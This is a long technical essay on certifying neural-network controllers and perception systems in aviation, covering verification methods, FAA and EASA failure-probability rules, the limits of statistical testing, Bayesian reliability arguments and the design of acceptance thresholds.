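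Worst-case methods avoid the problem of correlation because they cover every possible sequence of errors. For a taxiing airplane, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) computes the starting positions from which the airplane stays on the runway as long as the network's errors remain within given limits. Wider limits can only shrink this region. The result doesn't include how often errors exceed the limits, which is needed to calculate an hourly accident rate.

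The most recent work of this kind, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), trains a small network to generate the image a camera would see in each state. Extra inputs to the network represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a verifier can cover a range of conditions at once. Akinwande and colleagues tested the realism of the images on aircraft taxiing, but their closed-loop proofs are for a car's emergency braking. In the braking task, the method reached a definite answer for over 80% of the starting states with color images. They note that the proofs apply to the real system only as far as the generated images match what the camera sees.

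### Weighting errors by the risk they create

A closed-loop model can also show which errors matter most. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, studied a camera system that detects other aircraft and passes their positions to a collision-avoidance controller. They define a risk function ρ(s, ε), the expected future cost of making the error ε in state s if later errors follow their usual pattern. A setting in the function can give extra weight to the worst outcomes. In this application, ε is 1 if the network misses the intruder and 0 if it detects it, so the importance of a detection is

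w(s) = ρ(s, 1) − ρ(s, 0).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of a collision is 2% if the network detects the intruder now and 30% if it doesn't. The weight is the difference, 0.28. One second before impact, the risks might be 99% and 100%, so the weight is only 0.01 because detection comes too late to help. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to avoid the collision. Two networks that miss the same share of intruders can therefore differ greatly in safety, depending on when the misses happen.

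Corso and colleagues added the risk function to the training objective and generated more training images of the situations it weighted heavily. They then simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would end in a near mid-air collision if the aircraft took no action. Compared with ordinary training, the extra images reduced near mid-air collisions by 33%, and both changes together reduced them by 37%. Changing the training objective alone helped only slightly.

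These are relative improvements per dangerous encounter, in simulations where both aircraft start on straight paths. Corso and colleagues state that the method provides no safety guarantee. They count a near mid-air collision only when the aircraft are within 100 meters horizontally and 50 meters vertically, so their results aren't comparable with the 6.05% bound. Their risk function ignores false detections, which don't raise the collision risk in their model but would cause needless maneuvers.

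The same kind of calculation can also start from an acceptable collision risk and work back to the performance a detector needs. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) does this for aircraft collision avoidance, using a simplified detector whose chance of spotting an intruder falls linearly with distance. In 200 simulated encounters, the simplified detectors led to more near mid-air collisions than the neural networks they represented, though the trends were the same. Requirements based on them are therefore likely to be stricter than necessary, at least in encounters like the simulated ones.

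## What aviation rules require of a failure probability

An accident rate, such as the illustrative 5 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour for missed alerts, helps with approval only when compared with a requirement. For the equipment and systems of large airplanes, American and European regulators use almost the same rule, numbered 25.1309 in both sets of regulations. The rule states its main requirements in words, for example that any catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable". The matching numbers appear in guidance, which manufacturers may follow or replace with another method that the regulator accepts. The American guidance is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), or AC 25.1309-1B. The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a collection of rules and explanations from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both concern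 large airplanes, not the kind of drones that would carry ACAS Xu, but they contain the limit of one failure in a billion hours that Levy and Katz cite in their work on neural networks.

### Severity classes and their limits

A safety assessment starts with a list of failure conditions. Each is an effect on the airplane or on people, such as a wrong altitude on both pilots' displays, that one or more failures or errors contribute to. Engineers sort these conditions into five classes by severity, and each class has its own probability limit.

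| Class | Typical effects | Term in the rule | Limit per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience to passengers | none | none |
| Minor | slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | probable | 10⁻³ |
| Major | significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | a crew too overloaded to work reliably, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
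| Catastrophic | two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

The phrase "on the order of" makes these limits approximate. The FAA may accept up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one, because component failure rates are seldom precise.

The limits apply to the average probability per flight hour. In principle, the engineer predicts how often the condition will occur over the life of every airplane of the type and divides by their total flight hours. In practice, the engineer usually divides the probability for one typical flight by the flight's length. Suppose a condition has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ on a four-hour flight. If it can occur at any time, the average is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for a catastrophic condition. If it can occur only during landing, the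 FAA's method divides by one hour instead of four, so that a long cruise doesn't lower the average. The result is 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high even with the threefold tolerance.

The choice of class can matter more than the violation probability. In the previous section's illustration, the network misses an alert about once in a million flight hours. If the rules for large airplanes applied, this rate would be a tenth of the limit if engineers classed a missed alert as major, ten times the limit if they classed it as hazardous, and a thousand times the limit if they classed it as catastrophic.

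The needless turns in that illustration occur at 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. If engineers classified them as minor, they would not have to calculate a probability, since neither agency requires quantitative analysis for minor conditions. A precise violation probability for property 2 could still help engineers decide whether to retrain a network, but approval under these rules might not depend on it.

### Where one in a billion comes from

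The limit for catastrophic conditions goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. They concluded that a new design should have no more than one such accident in ten million hours from all its systems together. Checking this total would have required a numerical analysis of every system on the airplane, so they assumed that an airplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

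10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

EASA acknowledges that the figure of one hundred was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the same approach in 1982 and has kept the values because it judges that the resulting airplanes have been acceptably safe in service.

The FAA also warns against treating the values as accident-rate goals. The values help engineers judge hazards that statistics can describe, and they supplement engineering judgment. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the condition can occur. A single failure must not lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The FAA treats two failures as one if they could have a common cause and engineers cannot show that they are independent. For a collision-avoidance network, the same principle would favor a second, independent safeguard over more precise calculations about the network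 alone.

### What the calculation may assume

Converting a violation probability into an hourly rate requires assumptions about traffic and pilots, and FAA guidance restricts both. The FAA normally tells engineers to assume a probability of 1 for conditions the airplane is designed to handle, such as flying in cloud. Its guidance lists accepted probabilities for some rarer conditions. To use a different value, the manufacturer needs statistically valid data or supporting service experience.

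The earlier collision-avoidance example, with one 30-second encounter every 100 hours, allowed an error probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ for each decision during an encounter. If the engineer had no traffic data and had to assume one encounter in every flight hour, the allowed probability would fall to 3.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Records of real encounters could therefore justify an allowed probability a hundred times higher for the same network.

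The FAA adds that engineers must account for any dependence between the operating condition and the failure. A network's bad advisories depend entirely on the encounter, unlike a cracked pipe, which may have nothing to do with nearby traffic. Multiplying the average encounter rate by the average violation probability may give the wrong answer if the network fails mainly in the most common encounters.

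Neither agency currently considers it feasible to quantify the probability of pilot error. If the crew can recognize the problem and the response does not overload them, the engineer may assume that they respond correctly. Otherwise, the design or the task has to change. In their bound for VerticalCAS, Sydney Katz and colleagues made the more pessimistic assumption that the aircraft accelerates the wrong way after 20% of the alerts.

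### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

The limit of less than once in a billion hours applies to a failure condition in a critical system, and engineers calculate that condition's probability from random hardware failures. The rules do not require anyone to show that the software itself meets this limit. For hardware, engineers can use records from many similar parts to estimate how often a valve wears out or a chip burns out. Software does not wear out, and a programming mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances arise. Both agencies call such a mistake an error, and they specify that errors can cause failures but are not failures themselves.

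According to an EASA concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 (2024), engineers usually do not quantify the reliability of software. Their calculation of failure probability covers the hardware that runs the program and the reliability of the data it receives.

Suppose two flight computers run the same program, and the hardware of each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail within the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is below the limit for a catastrophic condition. But this calculation doesn't include the possibility that a mistake in the shared program disables both computers at once.

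Testing could not provide that term either. To show with 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need 4.6 billion hours of realistic testing without a failure, which would take one copy of the system about 525,000 years. The agencies therefore rely on development assurance, a planned set of activities meant to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product.

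Engineers use ARP4754, an industry document from the standards body SAE International, to assign each function an assurance level based on how severe its failure could be. The level is normally A if the failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. Engineers then assign a level to each piece of software and hardware that performs the function. They can sometimes assign a lower level if the design includes independent parts that protect against each other's errors.

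For software, the level determines which objectives apply from DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, which EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. The objectives concern the development work and the evidence it produces. Developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that fulfills it, review the results and test the program. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to comply, but a manufacturer can propose another way that gives an equivalent level of safety.

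Airbus objected that draft European guidance appeared to treat assurance levels as safety objectives. EASA replied that, for development errors, an objective such as "extremely improbable" is "translated into a level of confidence in the development assurance process", for example level A. For a given severity class, random failures must therefore stay within a probability limit, while the software must meet a set of development objectives. Meeting the level A objectives does not prove that the software's failure probability is below 10⁻⁹.

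This approach works less well for a neural network. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network only repeats a few simple operations. A handful of test inputs can exercise every line of it and both outcomes of its only decision, whether a sum is negative, but they reveal almost nothing about the roughly 13,000 weights that determine the advisory. EASA (2026) also notes that it may be difficult to describe a learned model's behavior fully through a chain of requirements. The ACAS Xu networks are unusual because the lookup table gives the intended answer for 120 million situations, whereas a network that recognizes aircraft in photographs has no such table.

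### What EASA asks of a neural network

Issue 02 of the concept paper contains EASA's most detailed published approach to this problem. It is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives for systems that assist people or work with them. The general aim is that a system using machine learning should create no more risk than an equivalent conventional system.

EASA will initially accept only applications in which the machine-learning part contains nothing at level A or B, the levels for the most severe failures. It also does not allow engineers to reduce the level of items within that part. EASA's reasons are that there is little operating experience with the guidance and that there is still no agreed way to meet some objectives for the highest levels. It intends to revisit the restriction as experience grows. For now, a manufacturer can't get approval for a network at level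 A by showing a very low error probability.

If the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA requires the manufacturer to estimate how likely a network at level C or below is to fail, which it does not require for ordinary software. The manufacturer first lists the ways the network can fail, such as missing an alert or advising a needless turn. It then chooses performance measures related to those failures, which should give a conservative estimate of the probability of each.

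The guaranteed bounds given earlier for network 2,2's probability of violating property 2 under sensor noise are 1.96% and 7.59%, and a conservative assessment would use 7.59%. An assessment could instead use the upper end of a confidence interval if it also states the chance that the interval is wrong. RoMA's fitted curve gives a single estimate with no margin for error, so that estimate would not be conservative by itself.

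EASA does not give a required error probability in its provisions on safety assessment. The manufacturer has to derive one from the severity of the failure condition and the design of the system. Suppose a network runs once a second, and every error immediately produces a major failure condition. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour then allows an error probability of

10⁻⁵ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ per decision.

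Showing this with 99% confidence would take about 1.7 billion random inputs without an error. A small network running a million times per second can process that many in less than half an hour, so the restriction to lower levels also makes the test feasible. Drawing 1.7 billion inputs that represent real service is harder.

EASA is cautious about such calculations. In a footnote, it calls relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "challenging" and says the subject needs further investigation.

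### Adding a margin for unseen inputs

A network usually makes fewer errors on its training examples than on new inputs. EASA calls the error on known data the in-sample error and the expected error on new inputs the out-of-sample error. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. A manufacturer can measure the in-sample error, establish an upper limit for the gap, and add the two:

out-of-sample error ≤ in-sample error + limit on the gap.

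EASA mentions two ways to find that limit. The first uses the complexity of the model. A network with many adjustable weights can fit many different patterns, including accidental ones, so it needs more data to rule out a lucky fit. If a network has b bits of adjustable information and N independent training examples, a simple version of the limit at 99% confidence is

gap ≤ √((b × ln 2 + ln 100) ÷ 2N).

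An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 weights of 32 bits each has 416,000 bits. The table's 120 million situations, divided among the 45 networks, give each about 2.7 million examples. These are not random samples from real traffic, but even if they were, the formula would only show that the gap is below about 23 percentage points. Researchers have developed tighter limits, but a general formula like this one can fall far short of establishing an error rate of one in a billion.

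The second way uses test data that played no part in training. By the sample-size formula given earlier, if the network made no errors on a million independent test inputs, its out-of-sample error would be at most 4.6 in a million, with 99% confidence.

If the margin is too large to meet the safety requirement, EASA suggests restricting the learning process so that a tighter limit applies, or changing the design of the system. It also notes that these errors are averages over all inputs, so they can hide failures in rare encounters. The manufacturer should therefore look for regions where errors concentrate and limit the network's use there or add protection.

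The assessment may consider steps that come after the network. For example, if the flight computer checks each output against property 2 and replaces any that violate it, the probability that a violation reaches the drone's controls is close to zero, although the network is unchanged. The replacement advisory would still need its own safety argument.

Using two networks helps only to the extent that they fail on different inputs. Suppose each fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of inputs. If half of each network's failures occur on inputs where the other also fails, both fail on 0.5%, 50 times as often. EASA therefore asks manufacturers who duplicate a function to check that the errors are uncorrelated. Two networks trained on the same table might well have correlated errors.

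### Inputs outside the intended range

A failure probability applies only to the kinds of input for which the manufacturer calculated it. EASA uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which the machine-learning part should work. The system should detect inputs outside this domain and remain safe when they occur. For ACAS Xu, a program could detect them by comparing the five input numbers with their permitted ranges. Camera images are harder to check because every pixel can have a normal value even if the scene is unlike anything in the training data. EASA suggests a separate detector for unfamiliar images, but that detector can also make mistakes.

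EASA distinguishes two sources of uncertainty within the domain. The first is missing knowledge, which more data can reduce. For example, the training data may contain few encounters at night. The second is randomness in the data, such as sensor noise, which remains even in a large data set. EASA wants manufacturers to reduce this randomness as far as practical and to allow for the rest in any quantitative assessment.

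Monitoring continues after approval. The manufacturer has to decide in advance which data to record and which values should trigger an investigation. Again, EASA does not set the trigger values. The manufacturer can then repeat the original safety analysis with data from service. The repeated analysis could show, for example, that a new route has brought more of the encounters in which a network often fails, provided the recorded data include enough of them.

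### Rules still in preparation

EASA is turning parts of this guidance into formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements and should maintain the current level of safety. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported in September 2026 that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses. It plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

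When EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024, it expected to complete its guidance with the help of research projects and industry standards. The joint EUROCAE and SAE working group responsible for ED-324/ARP6983 was preparing one of these standards. The research projects included MLEAP, which studied generalisation, the completeness of data and the robustness of models.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also extends the guidance to advanced automation (Level 3), where the person responsible may be far away or absent. Issue 02 places a system at Level 2 if a person can override every decision, and gives an operator supervising a fleet of drones as an example of Level 3. A drone that follows ACAS Xu advisories by itself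 could belong to either level, depending on how closely its operator can supervise it.

In its September 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA suggests questions to ask about a proposed AI system. One is how the manufacturer verified that the model performs its function at "an appropriate level of performance" and has the necessary generalisation and robustness. Another is how this evidence relates to the safety assessment. The paper does not specify an appropriate error probability.

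## Whether and how to set an acceptance threshold

EASA leaves the manufacturer to work out what error probability a network must meet. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain before anyone tests the network. The input domain defines the disturbances the system must withstand, such as sensor noise or glare. The developer would then use RoMA or gRoMA, the curve-fitting tools described earlier, to compute an upper bound on the network's failure probability. The network would pass if the bound is no higher than δ.

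### The case for a number

The argument rests on four premises.

1. Laws on high-risk AI require developers to show that the risk is acceptable but do not say what failure probability is acceptable.
2. That is a value judgment, so a public authority should make it, not the developer.
3. Once the authority has fixed δ and the input domain, a statistical test can determine whether a network meets them.
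4. A network that meets them is safe enough to use within that domain.

If all four are true, authorities should publish thresholds and approve the networks that pass.

The claim about missing numbers fits the EU AI Act, which, according to Levy and Perl, requires documentation of risk management and robustness without specifying the form of evidence. Aviation has numerical thresholds for failure conditions but none for a neural network. Levy and Perl nevertheless present aviation as proof that such thresholds work, citing a claim that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That record supports a different approach, because DO-178 sets development objectives instead of a failure probability.

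The claim about value judgments is the best supported. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the number of accidents society tolerates in exchange for mobility. If no threshold is published, someone still makes that judgment, but it stays hidden in the developer's choice of training objective.

The claim about the statistical test is the weakest. RoMA's calculation is valid only if the network's scores fit a normal curve, possibly after a transformation. If they don't, Levy and Perl allow the developer to narrow the input domain until the scores fit, and to flag the excluded inputs as uncertified. The fit of the scores would then help determine the domain, which the authority was supposed to decide, and the excluded inputs could be the most dangerous ones.

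Levy and Perl themselves identify a weakness in the last premise. If the authority chooses a domain that misses the real hazards, a network can pass the test and still be unsafe.

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with a camera system that brakes a car automatically when it detects a pedestrian. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour and divide this budget among glare, lens damage and sensor noise:

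total risk ≈ ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + ω₃P₃ ≤ δ.

P₁ is the probability of failure under glare, and ω₁ is how often glare occurs. The other two terms are defined the same way for lens damage and noise.

The example describes the steps but reports no sample size, failure count or measured failure probability. It therefore doesn't support Levy and Perl's statement that the procedure "produces a concrete, auditable certificate" for such a system. They do acknowledge that full validation would require a real deployed system.

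The units don't match either, because RoMA estimates the probability that one disturbed image causes an error, while δ is a limit per hour. Sensor noise is always present, so its weight is 1. If the camera takes ten images a second, a network that fails on one noisy image in a billion would pass the test but produce 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, 36,000 times the target. If every failure counts, the limit per image would have to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ to meet the hourly target. As with collision avoidance, the limit may be looser if later images correct an error.

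The example also tests only images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian before the disturbance, so it would not measure how often the car brakes for no reason.

### Rates too low to test

Two papers from 1993 argue that nobody can demonstrate such low rates by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, of NASA, consider a system with a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure. Extrapolating from a program's past improvement doesn't help much. One experimental program was projected to reach the target after programmers removed 23 bugs, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

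Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something an observer can hold beliefs about. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without a failure, then

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

For an even chance of another billion hours without a failure, the system must already have run for a billion hours.

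A small network partly escapes this argument because it runs much faster in a test than in service. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time before the first failure as

R × K × t ÷ P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per second in service, t is the length of the mission in seconds, and P is the permitted probability of failure. With one input per second in service and a tenth of a second per test, the ten-hour mission again requires about 114,000 years. An ACAS Xu network that processes a million inputs per second would need about 14 months, or less on several processors. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each answer is correct can take longer than running the program, but for property 2 this only means comparing five scores.

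In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the program that judges the answers is correct. For an aircraft classifier, another doubt is whether trillions of generated inputs resemble real traffic. The infeasibility argument therefore rules out testing a complete aircraft to 10⁻⁹ per hour, but not testing a small network for a simple property under an assumed input distribution.

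### Relying on other safeguards

One reply to the infeasibility argument is that the network doesn't have to achieve the whole rate alone. Suppose three programs vote on every decision, and each fails on one input in a million. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail together is about 3 × 10⁻¹² per input. At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Ordinary testing of the three programs appears to support this figure.

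But Butler and Finelli show that this result depends almost entirely on assuming that the programs fail independently. Without that assumption, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Measuring how often the programs fail together would require the same impractical amount of testing. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini add that even separately developed versions tend to fail together on harder inputs.

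A simple monitor is more promising, because engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods. If the limit on undetected dangerous errors is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous errors, the network can make up to 10⁻⁵ such errors per hour. Engineers must measure the miss rate on the network's actual errors, since a monitor that works well on ordinary inputs may fail on the same inputs the network misclassifies.

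The British nuclear industry has used a similar division of labor. Littlewood and Strigini report draft guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower probability of failure had to add separate safety mechanisms.

A monitor may also need its own threshold. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a checker that can reject a self-driving car's planned movement. In their example, the checker makes 50,000 decisions, of which two are needless interventions and two are failures to intervene when it should. An assessor with a log that recorded only "four failures" could not tell whether all four were missed hazards. They find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when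 an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

Some decisions are hard to label. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. An assessor has to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the label then depends on the simulation.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The other main reply is to combine the test results with what engineers already know. Bayesian statistics can do this, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Few engineers could justify one in detail. When a test produces few or no failures, an arbitrary choice of prior can largely determine the result.

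Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the engineer for a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is at most g". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable result. If the engineer wants to show that the failure probability is at most p, where p is greater than g, and n independent inputs produce no failures, the worst prior puts all its weight on two values. One is g itself, and the other is just above p. With prior confidence θ, the confidence after the test is at least

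θ(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

To reach confidence c, the number of inputs must therefore be about

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ (p − g).

Suppose p is one in a million, g is one in ten million, and the engineer wants 99% confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the failure probability is at most g | Inputs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 million |
| 90% | 2.7 million |
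| 98% | 0.8 million |
| 99% | none |

The classical formula requires 4.6 million inputs, although its "99% confidence" describes the test procedure, not a belief about this network. The reduction in testing comes entirely from the prior confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already relatively high.

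One failure raises the testing requirement from 2.7 million inputs to about 9.3 million, given 90% prior confidence and assuming that no network could fail less than once in a billion inputs. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, all of the engineer's prior confidence was that the network is nearly perfect, and a failure is strong evidence against that. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, also find that each failure greatly increases the testing required. They warn that if test results may be correlated and the initial confidence is too low, even favorable results can eventually reduce confidence.

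The difficulty is justifying the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, verification of simple safety monitors, and the record of similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper shows how little a short record supports. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

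Ten successes give about 92%, and reaching 99% takes 98 successes. Each success must be a network known to have met the target, and establishing that takes extensive testing or a long time in service. ACAS Xu networks have no known service record, so a high prior would have to come from proofs and simulations.

### Whether design faults have a failure rate

Butler and Finelli point out that the randomness in a software failure probability comes from the inputs, and Mangal and colleagues make the same point about trained networks. Butler and Finelli still accept that a program is either correct or incorrect from the beginning, which is why some engineers object to assigning software a failure probability.

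This reply shows that the number has a meaning, but not that anyone can demonstrate it. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 is less consistent. The standard highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical software but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

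Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article describes two groups who reject a probabilistic requirement for software. One group thinks people are tempted to deceive themselves with the numbers, and wants better development practices. The other uses the infeasibility argument to defend existing certification. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between these positions means asking which practices make accidents less likely, which is itself a question about probability.

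Salako and Muhammad explain that, for road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by a function's limitations when no component is faulty. For example, a car's camera software might run as designed but still miss a pedestrian in fog. If an ACAS Xu network were part of a car, its violations of property 2 would fall under ISO 21448, because the network computes exactly what its weights specify. ISO 21448 requires design, verification and validation work, and further activities once vehicles are in service, to support an argument that the vehicle avoids unreasonable risk. Deciding what risk is unreasonable still requires either a number or a judgment.

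### Allowing for uncertain traffic

A third objection is that a threshold encourages false precision. An engineer may report a violation probability of 2.00% when nobody knows the traffic well enough to say whether the true probability is 1% or 6%. The engineer can instead calculate the probability for several plausible input distributions and report the range.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network's violation probability is 0.4% in cruise traffic, 1.1% near airports and 6% along a coast with many slow aircraft. If the shares of the three kinds of traffic are w₁, w₂ and w₃, the overall probability is

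0.4% × w₁ + 1.1% × w₂ + 6% × w₃.

The shares add up to 1, so the result cannot exceed 6%. Three calculations therefore cover every possible mixture. If the threshold is 5%, the network fails, but an authority could approve it for operators who stay away from the coast.

The range depends on which distributions the engineer includes. If the engineer allows every possible distribution, the upper end is 100% for any network with even one violation, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on that input. If the list is too short, it may omit conditions that a drone will meet. The authority therefore has to specify the distributions along with the threshold. Choosing them is still a judgment, but other people can examine it more easily than one hidden in a single average.

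### Four kinds of threshold

Suppose a network violates property 2 on exactly 2% of the region the property covers, measured by either volume or traffic. In the earlier illustrative figures, a drone has an encounter every 100 hours, and one encounter in 1,000 enters the region. If each visit counts as one input, the violation rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

| Kind of threshold | Rule in this example | Verdict |
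|---|---|---|
| Absolute | no more than 10⁻³ violations per flight hour | pass |
| Relative | no more violations than the original lookup table | pass only if the table's rate is at least 2% |
| As low as reasonably practicable | no worthwhile reduction left undone | fail, unless the engineer can justify leaving the violations |
| Zero tolerance | no violation of property 2 | fail |

The network's probability of an unsafe output is 5,000 times below the absolute threshold, which is the aviation limit for minor failure conditions. If an authority instead allowed violations on at most 1% of the region, the same network would fail. An absolute threshold is easy to compare across products, but it may permit harm that a developer could easily avoid.

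A relative threshold sets the acceptable risk at that of the system already in use, so no one has to decide how much risk is acceptable in general. But the comparison can be ambiguous when it involves more than one measure. In Julian and colleagues' simulations, the networks did no worse than the table on near mid-air collisions but slightly worse on reversed turns. Littlewood and Strigini noticed the same problem with alarm systems in 1993, where a new model may miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

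The network could also be compared with a pilot. If a pilot would turn needlessly in 0.1% of such situations, a network that does so in 2% makes this error 20 times as often, but the pilot may miss more real conflicts. An authority may also require the network to be safer than a pilot. Zhao and colleagues mention engineering goals of making self-driving cars 100 or 1,000 times safer than the average human driver.

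The British regulatory principle "as low as reasonably practicable" requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability helps to show that a developer has met this requirement. He expects measurement to be impractical in some cases, so standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

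The hypothetical network's violation rate is easy to reduce because the flight computer can detect and replace every violating output, so a rate of 2% is hard to defend. The engineer could answer that the replacement advisory might cause new problems, or that the drone would often make a needless turn anyway. Whether 2% is acceptable therefore depends partly on the benefits and drawbacks of reducing it.

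Under zero tolerance, the network would fail if it had even one violation. A verifier can determine whether a violation exists without needing an input distribution, but the rule must be worth enforcing absolutely. For property 2, zero tolerance would reject nearly all the networks the property applies to because of behavior that people familiar with the system had accepted.

A combination of these rules would suit the ACAS Xu networks better than any one of them. Zero tolerance is reasonable for property 3, since a missed alert could contribute to a collision and a verifier can prove compliance for networks of this size. For property 2, an absolute limit and a duty to make easy improvements would be more proportionate. A large camera network would need a different solution, because verifiers often can't prove compliance for networks that large.

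### What a threshold has to specify

An authority that has chosen the kind of threshold must still settle the details. Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 inputs for the hypothetical network and finds 200 violations.

| Choice | One option | Another option |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 2% of inputs in the region | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour |
| Input distribution | uniform over the region | the worst of several traffic profiles |
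| Result to compare | estimate of 2% | upper limit of 2.35% at 99% confidence |
| Confidence level | 95%, with an upper limit of 2.25% | 99%, with an upper limit of 2.35% |
| Properties | property 2 alone | all ten properties together |
| Who decides | the developer, after the test | an authority, before the test |

The natural unit for a threshold depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate over time for a system that is always in control, and a probability per demand for one that acts only in an emergency. A collision-avoidance network computes an advisory every second, but its advisories matter mainly during encounters, so a limit per encounter may be more useful than one per hour. Fleet size also matters. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

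If the authority requires an upper limit, it should also specify the formula for calculating it. The 2.35% in the table comes from the exact probabilities for 10,000 independent inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of about 3.5% for the same data, so if the threshold were 3%, the network would pass with the first formula and fail with the second.

A confidence level is necessary because evidence never removes all doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call this doubt epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what is true rather than about chance events. This doubt can affect the probability of failure more than the threshold does. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a system fails once in a billion demands but thinks there is a 1% chance that it fails once in a thousand. The assessor's overall probability of failure on the next demand is then about one in 100,000,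 almost entirely because of the 1% doubt. Lowering the claimed rate to one in a trillion would barely change that figure.

Raising the confidence often requires fewer additional inputs than lowering the violation probability. If no input causes a failure, raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% doubles the number of inputs required, while lowering the violation probability to a tenth multiplies it by ten.

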